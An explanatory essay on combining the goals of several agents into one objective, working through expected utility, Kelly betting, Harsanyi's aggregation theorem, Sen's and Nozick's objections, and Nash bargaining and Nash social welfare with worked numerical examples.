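# Aggregating the goals of many agents into a single objective

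## What it means to combine goals, and where the logarithm comes in

Preference aggregation is the problem of combining the goals of several agents into one goal that the group can act on. In this literature, an agent is anything that has preferences and chooses between options, such as a person, a firm, a committee, or one component of a larger system. Families face the problem when they book a holiday, as do governments when they rank policies and engineers when their software takes instructions from many users at once. Each group needs a joint objective, the single quantity that the group, or whoever acts for it, will try to maximize.

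The two best-known ways to combine the goals of a group's members are to add their utilities, which a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports, and to multiply them, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the utilities' logarithms. Logarithms are also used in the theory of gambling to work out how much of their money a bettor should risk, but they serve a different purpose there.

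### One agent's goals as numbers

Suppose Ana and Ben are planning a trip together and can go to the beach, the city or the mountains. Ana likes the beach best and the mountains least, but that ranking leaves open whether she likes the city nearly as much as the beach or barely more than the mountains. The standard way to find out is to offer her a choice between the city for certain and a lottery that sends her to the beach with some probability and otherwise to the mountains. If she is indifferent when the chance of the beach is 60 percent, we can write 10 for the beach, 6 for the city and 0 for the mountains. Ben likes the mountains best and the beach least, and he is indifferent between the city and an even chance of the other two, so we write 10 for the mountains, 5 for the city and 0 for the beach.

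These numbers are a utility function, which represents an agent's preferences over uncertain outcomes. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the slogan of expected utility theory as choosing the act with the highest expected utility. Buchak's *Decision Theory* explains why we should think such numbers exist. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey a short list of axioms, then some utility function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. An observer can recover the whole function from the agent's pairwise choices, without relying on introspection.

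The function is unique only up to a positive affine transformation. If we multiply all of Ana's numbers by 7 and add 32, they still describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The size of the unit and the position of zero are conventions, so Buchak does not count the zero point among the "real" facts about an agent's utilities.

### Why there is no common unit

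The convention is harmless for one agent, but when there are two it decides where they go. Adding the numbers above gives 10 for the beach, 10 for the mountains and 11 for the city, so the city wins. Tripling Ben's numbers doesn't change his preferences, but the totals become 10 for the beach, 21 for the city and 30 for the mountains, so the mountains win.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes several kinds of comparison. In a level comparison, we ask whether Ana is at least as well off in the city as Ben is in the mountains. In a unit comparison, we ask how large Ana's gain from one change is as a multiple of Ben's gain from another. In a zero comparison, we ask whether someone is above or below some meaningful zero. If anyone may rescale and shift each person's utility function separately, none of these questions has an answer across persons. We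 can still say that Ana's step from the mountains to the city is one and a half times her step from the city to the beach, but not that her step is bigger than Ben's.

People compare each other's utilities every day. A cook makes a unit comparison when switching from Marmite pâté to chocolate crêpes because one guest finds Marmite revolting and another likes it only a little better than crêpes. Economists nevertheless long held that such comparisons were impossible. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) quotes Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1932, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." List argues that observable evidence always fits several rival ways of scaling people's utilities, but that this does not make comparison impossible. One can choose among these scalings by giving certain states of affairs a moral significance,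 or by assuming a fixed link between utility and something observable.

One obvious way to choose the scale is to give everyone the same range, from 0 for their worst option to some fixed number for their best. The figures for Ana and Ben already do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people's best options differ enormously in cost. It is not obviously fair to treat a modest eater with a plate of cheap food as exactly as well off as someone who is satisfied only by caviar and has it. Choosing a scale therefore requires a judgement about fairness, even when the choice looks purely technical.

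### Weights and zero points

A weight is the share of influence an agent has in the joint objective. With weights, the sum becomes

w(Ana) × u(Ana) + w(Ben) × u(Ben).

Tripling Ben's weight has the same effect as tripling his utilities. Garrabrant (2022) points out in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* that this one multiplier combines two separate decisions: how much Ben should count, and how to convert his utilities to Ana's scale. An argument that everyone should count equally settles only the first.

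The zero point is the outcome at which an agent's utility is set to zero, and in bargaining it is often what the agent gets if the talks fail. In a sum it makes no difference, because moving Ben's zero adds the same amount to every option. In a product it matters a great deal. Nash welfare is the weighted product of the agents' utilities above their zero points, with the weights as exponents. Taking logarithms turns it into

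w(Ana) × log u(Ana) + w(Ben) × log u(Ben),

where each u now counts upward from that agent's zero point. The two versions always rank options alike, since a larger product has a larger logarithm.

If each person's zero is their least favourite trip and both have equal weights, the products are 0 for the beach, 0 for the mountains and 30 for the city. Tripling Ben's numbers raises the city's product to 90 and leaves the others at 0, so the city is still chosen. A change of unit never affects the choice, because it multiplies every option's product by the same factor. But the choice can change if the zero moves, for example if both stay at home when they can't agree and utility is measured from there. Ana likes home exactly as much as the mountains, so her numbers stay the same. For Ben, home is as far below the beach as the beach is below the mountains, so the beach is now worth 10 to him,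 the city 15 and the mountains 20. The products become 100 for the beach, 90 for the city and 0 for the mountains, so the beach is chosen. Going to the city instead would raise Ben's utility by 50 percent but cut Ana's by 40 percent. The product depends on these proportional changes, which together would lower it by 10 percent.

Adding therefore requires a common unit, and multiplying requires a zero point for each agent. Neither comes free with the preferences.

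### One bettor and a coin

The other source of logarithms is deciding how much to stake on a favourable bet. Ana has $100 and thinks a coin will land heads 60 percent of the time. Someone offers her even odds, so each dollar she stakes on heads either earns another dollar or is lost.

If she cares only about expected money, she should stake everything. Each dollar at risk gains 20 cents on average, so staking all $100 gives the highest expected result, $120. But if she keeps staking everything, a single loss leaves her with nothing. Ferguson's *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* describes a gambler who stakes everything on each of 20 days, using an even better coin that wins two times in three. The gambler's expected fortune is 315 times the starting sum, but the chance of ending with nothing is 99.97 percent.

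Kelly betting means staking money so as to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. On a logarithmic scale every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100 to $200 counts for as much as going from $200 to $400, and falling to zero is infinitely bad. For a stake of s dollars Ana's expected log wealth is

0.6 × log(100 + s) + 0.4 × log(100 − s).

At the peak, a slightly larger stake adds as much in the winning case as it takes away in the losing one, which gives 0.6/(100 + s) = 0.4/(100 − s). Cross-multiplying, 60 − 0.6s = 40 + 0.4s, and so s = 20. The curve bends downward everywhere, so this is a maximum. Some values around it, in natural logarithms:

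| Stake | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Expected wealth | Expected change in log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | 0 |
| $10 | $110 | $90 | $102 | 0.0150 |
| $20 | $120 | $80 | $104 | 0.0201 |
| $30 | $130 | $70 | $106 | 0.0147 |
| $40 | $140 | $60 | $108 | −0.0024 |
| $100 | $200 | $0 | $120 | minus infinity |

Expected wealth increases with each row of the table. Expected log wealth peaks at a stake of $20, and at twice that stake, $40, it is slightly lower than if Ana didn't bet at all.

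For other odds, let p be the bettor's probability of winning, b the net payout per dollar staked and f the fraction of wealth at risk. The quantity to maximise is p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f), and the same steps lead to

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

At even odds, b is 1 and the formula becomes 2p − 1, which is 20 percent for Ana's coin. If the coin paid two dollars for each dollar staked, she should risk 40 percent. When f is negative, the bet is bad and the right stake is zero. Because p is the bettor's own estimate, two Kelly bettors with different opinions of the same coin will stake different amounts.

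The rule is named after John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives results over a noisy private wire before the bookmakers hear them. He derived a general solution, and the formula above is the case with a single favourable outcome. Daniel Bernoulli had already proposed the logarithm in 1738 as everyone's utility function for wealth, arguing that money brings less satisfaction the more of it one has. Kelly wrote that his gambler maximises expected log capital because logarithms add up over repeated bets, not because of how the gambler feels about money. Both accounts give the same $20 stake, but people still argue over which is right, as in the online essay *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* and the long dispute beneath it.

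The Kelly bettor is an idealised agent, like the expected-utility maximiser, and real people do not bet this way by instinct. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin with a 60 percent chance of heads. Only five had heard of the Kelly rule. Eighteen bet their whole balance on a single toss at some point, and 28 percent of the players went bust. Payouts were capped at $250 and almost all the players had wealth beyond the $25, so they had good reasons not to bet exactly the Kelly fraction of 20 percent. But those reasons do not justify betting on tails, which two-thirds of them did at least once.

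### Three places for the logarithm

Suppose Ben also has $100 but can't bet on the coin, and Ana's wins and losses are hers alone. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set each person's utility equal to the number of dollars they hold, so having none gives a utility of zero, and we weight the two people equally. How much Ana should stake then depends on where we apply the logarithm.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Ana's stake |
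|---|---|---|
| Kelly betting | expected value of log(Ana's wealth) | $20 |
| Nash welfare | log(Ana's expected utility) + log(Ben's expected utility) | $100 |
| Pooled growth | expected value of log(Ana's wealth + Ben's wealth) | $40 |

Although logarithms are usually associated with caution, Nash welfare favors betting the full $100 here. It averages over heads and tails within each person's expected utility before taking the logarithm. Ben's term is fixed and Ana's grows with her expected dollars, so she should bet everything. The logarithm here penalizes inequality between people. If $200 were divided between the two, an even split would give a product of 10,000, while a split of $199 to $1 would give 199.

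Pooled growth, by contrast, depends only on pooled wealth, the total held by a group that shares its gains and losses. The growth rate is the average change per round in the logarithm of that total. With $200 in the pool, the 20 percent rule gives a bet of $40. The whole $40 comes from Ana, so tails would leave her with $60 while Ben still has $100, but this doesn't affect the objective. An even split of $200 and a split of $199 to $1 are equally good under it. Supporters of this objective point to how pooled wealth compounds over many rounds.

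The confusion arises partly because the answers can coincide. If Ana's utility were the logarithm of her money, as Bernoulli proposed, then her expected utility would be the quantity that a Kelly bettor maximises, and maximising Nash welfare would also mean staking $20. The formula would then contain two logarithms, one expressing Ana's attitude to money and the other balancing her utility against Ben's.

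### Who counts as one agent

So far we have assumed that there are two agents, Ana and Ben, but the number of agents is often a choice. A partition is a way of dividing the same people, parts or resources into units that each count as one agent. Bloc voting is a familiar example. Nine residents live on three streets, three to a street, and vote on whether to build a playground. On two of the streets, two residents are in favour and one is against; on the third, all three are against. The playground loses by five votes to four if each resident has one vote, but with the same preferences it wins by two to one if each street casts one vote for its majority view.

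A method of combining goals is partition-robust if it gives the same decision however the group's members are divided into agents. To test a method for this, we have to specify what a merged unit wants and how much weight it has. In the playground vote, each street wants what most of its residents want, and every street has one vote. With utilities, a merged unit might maximise the sum or the product of its members' utilities, and it might have their combined weight or the weight of a single agent. With money, the members of a unit might keep separate budgets or share one.

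Suppose Ana's two sisters join the trip and have exactly the same tastes as Ana. Do the three bargain with Ben as three agents or as one, and does the destination depend on the answer?

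## The case for adding utilities

With a weighted sum, Ana and her sisters contribute the same total whether we write their terms separately or merge them, provided the merged term keeps the weight of all three sisters. But why should the travellers add their utilities at all? Utilitarians, who hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, long took adding for granted. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on everyone but never justified the summing. John Harsanyi offered a justification in 1955, with a theorem about groups that choose between lotteries.

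### What Harsanyi proved

Take a fixed group of people and a finite list of outcomes, and consider every lottery over those outcomes. The theorem, in its usual modern form, has three assumptions:

1. Each member's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The group's preferences obey the same axioms.
3. The group respects the Pareto condition. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it.

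The axioms require that an agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences aren't circular, and that no outcome is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. They also include the independence axiom, which says that a preference between two options shouldn't change when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. People disagree about whether a group's preferences should satisfy that axiom.

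Now choose any utility functions u₁, …, uₙ that represent the members' preferences by expected utility, and any such function U for the group. Harsanyi's conclusion is that there are positive weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery,

U = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + b.

The constant never affects a choice. Harsanyi's original version assumed only that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. That is enough for a weighted sum, but it allows negative weights, which would make the group count a member's gain as a loss. The stronger Pareto condition guarantees that positive weights exist. Everyone must also agree on the probabilities. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) notes that the result fails when members have different beliefs.

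### Where the plus sign comes from

The usual proofs rely on linear algebra, but *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an argument that needs little more than coin tosses. The paper's example uses two fruit-eaters, but the argument works equally well for Ana and Ben.

Suppose Ana might get a surfing lesson on the trip and Ben a guided climb, and each cares only about their own treat. The group can toss a fair coin in either of two ways:

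| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Both get their treat | Neither does |
| Split | Only Ana gets hers | Only Ben gets his |

Ana has an even chance of her lesson in both lotteries, and Ben has an even chance of his climb. Both are indifferent, so by the Pareto condition the group is too. Since the group maximises expected utility,

½U(both) + ½U(neither) = ½U(Ana only) + ½U(Ben only).

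If we set U(neither) to 0, this becomes U(both) = U(Ana only) + U(Ben only).

Shorter treats work the same way. Suppose Ana is indifferent between a short lesson and a 60 percent chance of the full one. Ben gets nothing in either case, so the group must be indifferent as well, and a short lesson for Ana alone is worth 0.6 × U(Ana only). If Ben would trade a short climb for an even chance of the full one, his short climb is worth 0.5 × U(Ben only). Repeating the coin argument with the short treats gives

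U(both short) = 0.6 × U(Ana only) + 0.5 × U(Ben only).

The 0.6 and 0.5 are Ana's and Ben's own utilities, on scales from 0 to 1. U(Ana only) and U(Ben only) are their weights.

We have to get the weights from the group's preferences. Suppose the group is indifferent between giving Ana alone her full lesson and a one-in-three chance of giving both people their full treats. If both full treats are worth 30 together, Ana's weight is 10 and Ben's is 20. Two short treats are then worth 6 + 10 = 16, so the group would rather give Ben his full climb, worth 20, and Ana nothing.

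A group that cares about equality might reasonably prefer the matched lottery, in which Ana and Ben always end up equal, to the split lottery, in which one of them always goes without. The Pareto condition forbids this preference because each member's prospects are the same in both lotteries. Greaves lists this concern among the reasons for rejecting the condition when it applies to risky prospects rather than to final outcomes. Harsanyi answered that a group has no interests beyond those of its members, so a preference that improves nobody's prospects has no basis. The disagreement is about whether equality matters apart from each person's prospects.

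Any joint objective other than a weighted sum violates at least one of the assumptions. For example, the product of expected utilities satisfies the Pareto condition but violates the independence axiom.

The example also assumes that any treat for Ana can go with any treat for Ben. Harsanyi's proof needed this assumption, though Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that he made it explicit only in 1992. A shared holiday violates it, since everyone goes to the same place. The theorem still holds in such cases, but the weights may not be unique. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) states the condition for uniqueness, which amounts to saying that no member's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Ana and her two sisters violate this condition because their tastes are identical. Giving them weights of 1, 1 and 1 produces the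 same group choices as 3, 0 and 0, or even 4, 0 and −1, so the group's preferences determine only the sisters' combined weight.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi had another argument for adding utilities, first published in 1953. He imagined an observer who must choose the destination while facing an equal chance of becoming Ana or Ben and having that person's tastes. The observer obeys the expected utility axioms and, if certain of becoming Ana, would rank the options as Ana does. Harsanyi held that this observer's choices are the impartial ones.

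Suppose the observer takes Ana's and Ben's original numbers for the three destinations at face value. With an equal chance of being each person, the observer's expected utility for a trip is the average of their two numbers. This is half the total we found by adding, so the trips rank in the same order and the city wins again.

But the observer also has to decide how being Ana at the beach compares with being Ben in the mountains. If the observer thinks the gap between Ben's best and worst trips is three times as large as the gap between Ana's, this has the same effect as tripling Ben's numbers, and the mountains win, even though the observer is still equally likely to become either person. A forum post, *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, quotes Harsanyi's claim that the average follows "without any additional ethical postulates". The claim is fair about how much each person counts,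 but the observer still has to supply the exchange rate between Ana's utilities and Ben's.

The philosopher John Rawls later popularized a similar device, the veil of ignorance, but drew a different conclusion from it. His chooser picks the option whose worst position is best. Given a choice between utilities of 100 and 4 or 5 and 5, Rawls's chooser takes 5 and 5, while Harsanyi's compares the averages, 52 and 5, and takes 100 and 4. Both choosers are impartial, but they use different rules for deciding under uncertainty, and Harsanyi's rule follows standard decision theory.

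### What fixes the weights

Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most *weighted* utilitarianism. A weight can be hidden in the units used to measure a person's utility, so the lack of visible weights in a formula is not evidence that it treats people equally.

Harsanyi thought that groups compare people's utilities whether they mean to or not. A rational person acts as if they had assigned probabilities to rival hypotheses, even with little evidence, and he argued that someone who satisfies his axioms likewise acts as if they had compared people's utilities. The group that gave Ben twice Ana's weight has implicitly made such a comparison, but that doesn't show that its choices are fair to Ana.

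One way to get equal weights is to add a principle of impartiality, under which swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that everyone's utility must then depend on well-being in the same way, so an unweighted sum of utilities is enough. However, the principle makes sense only if we can already tell when two people are equally well off.

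### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in the 1970s. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent preferences between gambles, and nothing in the theorem connects these utilities to well-being.

Suppose well-being can be measured directly and everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Total well-being is the same whether Ana and Ben have 5 units each or Ana has 10 and Ben has none. But the utilities add up to about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one, so Harsanyi's group prefers the equal outcome. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, rather than utilitarianism. The same square root would make Ana turn down a double-or-quits bet on her own well-being. The theorem does establish a link between attitudes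 to risk and attitudes to inequality, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk stress. The group should maximise total well-being if people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being, and favour the worse off if people should be cautious about them.

John Weymark made a related point in 1991. If we square everyone's utilities, the new numbers rank the options in the same order, but the group's formula now has to add their square roots. On this view, the simple sum reflects our choice of numbers as much as anything about the group.

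Harsanyi was not persuaded by Sen's objection. He complained, in a passage Greaves quotes, that Sen would have us choose just as utilitarians do while refusing to call the numbers welfare, a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi was right not to see a problem. A cubic box that is "twice as big" as another might have twice the width, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves argues that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better, but the word fixed no single measure of how much better. Harsanyi chose a measure based on gambles and then showed that, given his axioms, a weighted version of utilitarianism is true on that measure.

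There are other ways to measure well-being. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in a given state would be as good as one year in good health, and some early utilitarians hoped to count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that these methods rest on assumptions of their own, such as that well-being adds up over the years of a life. So the gamble-based measure is a respectable choice, but preferring another one is not a logical mistake.

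Fleurbaey and Mongin tried to answer Sen on his own terms. They assume an observer who already ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare, on some independent measure, and who can extend that ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer's ranking must also match a weighted sum of the members' gamble-based utilities. If people's welfare can vary separately, the two sums can produce the same ranking only if each person's welfare is a rescaled version of their utility, so anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions is maximising a weighted sum of welfare.

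Much depends on whether the extension to lotteries is possible. In the square-root example it isn't, because total welfare ranks an equal split level with Ana having everything and with Ben having everything, and no weighted sum of square roots can do both. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions for everyone else can hardly reject them for utilitarianism itself. Greaves objects that they assume an independent measure of welfare, which is what is in doubt. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that he and Sen ignored a feature of expected utility theory, but still finds the reply built on it insufficient.

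Sen's objection that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure welfare matters if a government wants to use their sum to claim that total welfare has risen. A family that only wants its choices to reflect its members' preferences can use the sum even if Sen is right.

### The utility monster

Maximizing even a sum of genuine welfare can have unwelcome results. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Suppose Ana and Ben each get one unit of welfare from each dollar they receive, and the monster gets 100 from each dollar no matter how many it already has. Dividing $300 equally among the three yields 10,200 units in total, while giving it all to the monster yields 30,000. Maximizing the sum therefore means leaving Ana and Ben with nothing.

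A common defence is that we can't really imagine a utility monster. *Negative Utility Monsters* (2018), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, describes the reasoning: the outcome doesn't even strike us as good, which suggests that we aren't picturing welfare high enough to outweigh everyone else's suffering. This is a reason to distrust our reaction to the case, but it doesn't change which outcome would have the highest total if the monster existed.

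Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters*, which grew out of the post, reverses Nozick's example. This monster begins in immense suffering, and other people's small sacrifices would greatly relieve it. It seems plausible that this monster should come first, even though the arithmetic is the same. In the conclusion, which he quotes in *Num Nums* (2021), Chappell suggests that we react differently because we give priority to the worse off. That weakens Nozick's case as an objection to weighing one person's large gain against many small losses. But it is an awkward defence of adding up welfare, since someone who trusts the prioritarian reaction would instead add up something like the square root of each person's welfare.

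A sum can also turn an ordinary agent into a utility monster. If whoever writes down the joint objective multiplies Ben's utilities by 1,000, the mountains score 10,000, the city 5,006 and the beach 10, and Ana's wishes no longer affect the choice. Chappell's defence does not apply here, because it concerns a being with a great deal to gain, and Ben enjoys the mountains no more than before. Harsanyi's axioms do not exclude the multiplier either, because they are compatible with any positive weight.

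## The case for multiplying utilities

If the group multiplies utilities instead of adding them, scaling Ben's utilities up by a factor of 1,000 doesn't change the group's choice. For example, suppose Ana and Ben have ten units of a good to share, and neither gets anything unless they agree on a split. Ana values each unit at 1 and Ben values each at 3. If Ana gets x units, her utility is x and Ben's is 3(10 − x).

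| Rule | Condition | Ana's units | Ben's units | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | maximise 30 − 2x | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Equal utility | x = 3(10 − x) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Largest product | maximise 3x(10 − x) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

In the last row, the 3 multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect which split gives the largest product. If we rewrote Ben's value per unit as 0.5, the sum would be largest with everything going to Ana, and equal utility would mean 3⅓ units for her, but the product would still be largest at 5 each. The drawback is that the product gives this same split even if Ben really does want the units three times as much as Ana.

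### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out to determine how much two people should expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. His bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully aware of each other's preferences. They can agree on any available outcome, or on a lottery between outcomes. If they fail to agree, each gets the outcome of no cooperation, where Nash put the zero of both utility functions. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the assumptions about their agreement in modern form:

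1. *Pareto optimality.* No other available agreement makes one person better off without hurting the other.
2. *Symmetry.* If the available pairs of utilities stay the same when the two people swap places, both get the same utility.
3. *Scale invariance.* A new unit or zero for either person's utility function doesn't change the agreement.
4. *Contraction independence.* If some options disappear but the original agreement is still available, the bargainers stick with it.

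Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four, which is to choose the agreement with the largest product of gains over the fallback.

We can split the ten units without contraction independence. Scale invariance lets us divide Ana's utilities by 5 and Ben's by 15. Each unit is then worth 0.2 to either person, so their positions are interchangeable. Symmetry requires equal utilities, and Pareto optimality requires allocating all ten units, so each person gets 5.

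Most problems are more lopsided. For these, Nash rescaled both people's utilities so that the agreement with the largest product became (1, 1). No available pair can then add up to more than 2. Suppose one did, say (1 + a, 1 + b) with a + b positive. A lottery with a small chance t of that pair, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have the product

(1 + ta)(1 + tb) = 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab.

For small enough t this is above 1, which contradicts the assumption that 1 is the maximum. So every available pair lies on or below the line where the utilities add up to 2, and we can draw a symmetrical region under that line that contains them all. If everything in the region were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (1, 1). Removing the extra options leaves (1, 1) available, so by contraction independence (1, 1) is still chosen.

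In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money. Under the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so if Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their sum would rise from 17 to 18, but their product would fall to 56.

Nash meant his solution to describe what rational bargainers would agree to. He assumed symmetry to express that the bargainers are equally skilled, not that they have a moral claim to equal treatment. Kıbrıs points out that one can also read a bargaining rule as advice to an arbitrator, which is closer to the purpose of a joint objective. Models of haggling support Nash's reading. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two people take turns proposing how to divide a good until one accepts the other's offer.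 As both become more patient, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

An accurate prediction need not be fair, though. Suppose Ana becomes cautious about gambles, so that her utility for x units is √x. The product √x × 3(10 − x) peaks at 3⅓ units, so caution alone reduces her share by a third. Kıbrıs does the same calculation for a country negotiating tariffs with the European Union, and reports a general result that people do better against more risk-averse opponents. This makes sense in haggling, where someone who fears a breakdown gives way sooner, but it is hard to see why an arbitrator should reward boldness. The Nash rule also gives people a reason to lie, because when everyone knows how the other person ranks the options, each does best by claiming as little aversion to risk as possible.

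If we drop symmetry, the remaining assumptions also allow Ana and Ben to have different weights. When the weights add up to 1, Ana's fraction of the ten units equals her weight, so a weight of 0.6 gets her 6 units. Kıbrıs interprets the weights as bargaining power.

Critics have mostly attacked contraction independence. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a favourite plan, worth 100 to that person and nothing to the other, and a compromise is worth 75 to each. The compromise has the largest product, 5,625. Then someone finds a plan worth 100 to Ana and 70 to Ben. Its product is 7,000, so the group switches and Ben drops from 75 to 70, even though the group has only gained an option and the most either person could get is still 100.

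*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes different axioms that rule this out. Under its solution, everyone gets the same fraction of their best possible gain. Here that means a lottery with a 77 percent chance of the new plan and a 23 percent chance of Ben's favourite. The lottery is worth about 77 to each of them. A defender of the product can reply that the new plan raises Ana's utility by a third and lowers Ben's by only 7 percent. But Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is also scale-invariant, so the lack of a common unit doesn't by itself force a group to multiply utilities.

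### Ranking every option without comparing people

Nash's theorem picks out one agreement, but a joint objective should be able to rank any two options. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) assumed an "origin", a state that is among the worst for everyone, and proved that the Nash social welfare function is the only one that meets their criteria for a reasonable ranking.

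Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, describe a version that allows weights. It has four assumptions:

- An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher.
- The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities in those two options. (Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. Confusingly, many use the same name for Nash's contraction independence, which is a different condition.)
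- Each person's utilities are meaningful on that person's own scale, but comparisons between people are not.
- There is a benchmark at which everyone is worst off, and everyone's utility counts upward from it.

To see why these assumptions lead to multiplication, we can take any option and use each person's utility there as their unit, so that the option becomes (1, 1) for Ana and Ben. Suppose the group would accept a cut in Ben's utility to some fraction k in exchange for doubling Ana's, but no deeper cut, so that (2, k) is exactly as good as (1, 1). Because the units are arbitrary, the same trade must be neutral from every starting point. If it also makes no difference who is who, then (k, 2) is as good as (1, 1). Making the trade again from (k, 2) doubles Ana's utility and multiplies Ben's by k, which gives (2k, 2k). This must still be as good as (1, 1), so k must be one half. A doubling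 for one person therefore exactly offsets a halving for the other, and the same reasoning works for any other factor, so the group is ranking options by the product of the two utilities. If it does matter who is who, k can take another value and the product acquires weights.

Without the benchmark, we could shift each person's numbers as well as rescale them. With no fixed zero or unit, we can tell only which of two numbers is larger, so the group could use only people's rankings. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method based on rankings alone can meet the first two conditions in general unless one person always gets their way. Conley, Wilkie and McLean (1996) also reached impossibility results when they applied the axioms of Nash and of two rival bargaining theories to groups with no fallback. Once they fixed a reference point for measuring gains, the axioms could be satisfied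 again.

Ratios of utilities also show how much risk a person will accept to get their preferred option. In the holiday example, with staying at home set to zero, the beach was worth 10 to each person, and the city was worth 6 to Ana and 15 to Ben. Ana prefers the beach and would hold out for it rather than settle for the city if the risk of ending up at home were below 40 percent. Ben would hold out for the city only if that risk were below one third. Ana will accept the greater risk, and her choice, the beach, also has the larger product, 100 against 90. These two tests always agree when there are two people. *The ordinal Nash social welfare function* bases a group ranking directly on such probabilities, which extends the idea to people whose attitudes to risk don't fit expected utility theory.

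### Scales on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree

Garrabrant derives the product in another way, by making a utilitarian and an egalitarian agree. The utilitarian maximises average utility, like Harsanyi's observer, and the egalitarian maximises the lowest utility, like Rawls's chooser. Both need to know how to scale each person's utilities. The utilitarian also needs the probability of being each person, and the egalitarian needs the zero points. Garrabrant sees some hope of settling the probabilities and the zero points but no obvious way to settle the scales, and so suggests choosing scales on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree.

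In the ten-unit example, we can do this by counting each unit as worth 1 to Ben instead of 3. Every split then has a total utility of 10, so the utilitarian accepts 5 each, which is the only split the egalitarian accepts.

The general proof assumes that the group can use lotteries and that some option gives everyone a positive utility. Let pᵢ be the chance of being person i, and let A be the option that maximises the average logarithm,

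p₁ log u₁ + … + pₙ log uₙ.

Rescaling someone's utility only adds a constant to this expression, so A still maximizes it. We can therefore choose units in which everyone's utility at A is 1.

Now suppose the utilitarian finds an option B with a higher average utility. Person i gets 1 + dᵢ from B, and the weighted average of these differences is some positive number ε. Consider a lottery that leads to B with probability t and otherwise to A. Person i's expected utility is 1 + tdᵢ, so the average utility is 1 + tε, which rises at the rate ε as t increases. The average logarithm rises at the rate

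p₁d₁/(1 + td₁) + … + pₙdₙ/(1 + tdₙ).

At t = 0 every denominator is 1, so this is p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ, which equals ε. A small chance of B would therefore raise the average logarithm above its value at A. But A already has the highest average logarithm, so B cannot exist, and A is the utilitarian's choice. The egalitarian also chooses A, because any option that gave everyone more than 1 would have an average above 1, which no option has. This is Nash's argument about pairs that add up to more than 2, extended to any number of people and to unequal weights.

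Lloyd Shapley published a version of the result in 1969, as the economist Rachmilevitch notes in *The Nash bargaining solution* (2023). Garrabrant corrected the essay after a reader asked whether the agreed option is unique. With three people, we can make one person's units so small that they always have the lowest utility. An egalitarian who looks only at the lowest utility will then accept almost any treatment of the other two, and many options satisfy both parties.

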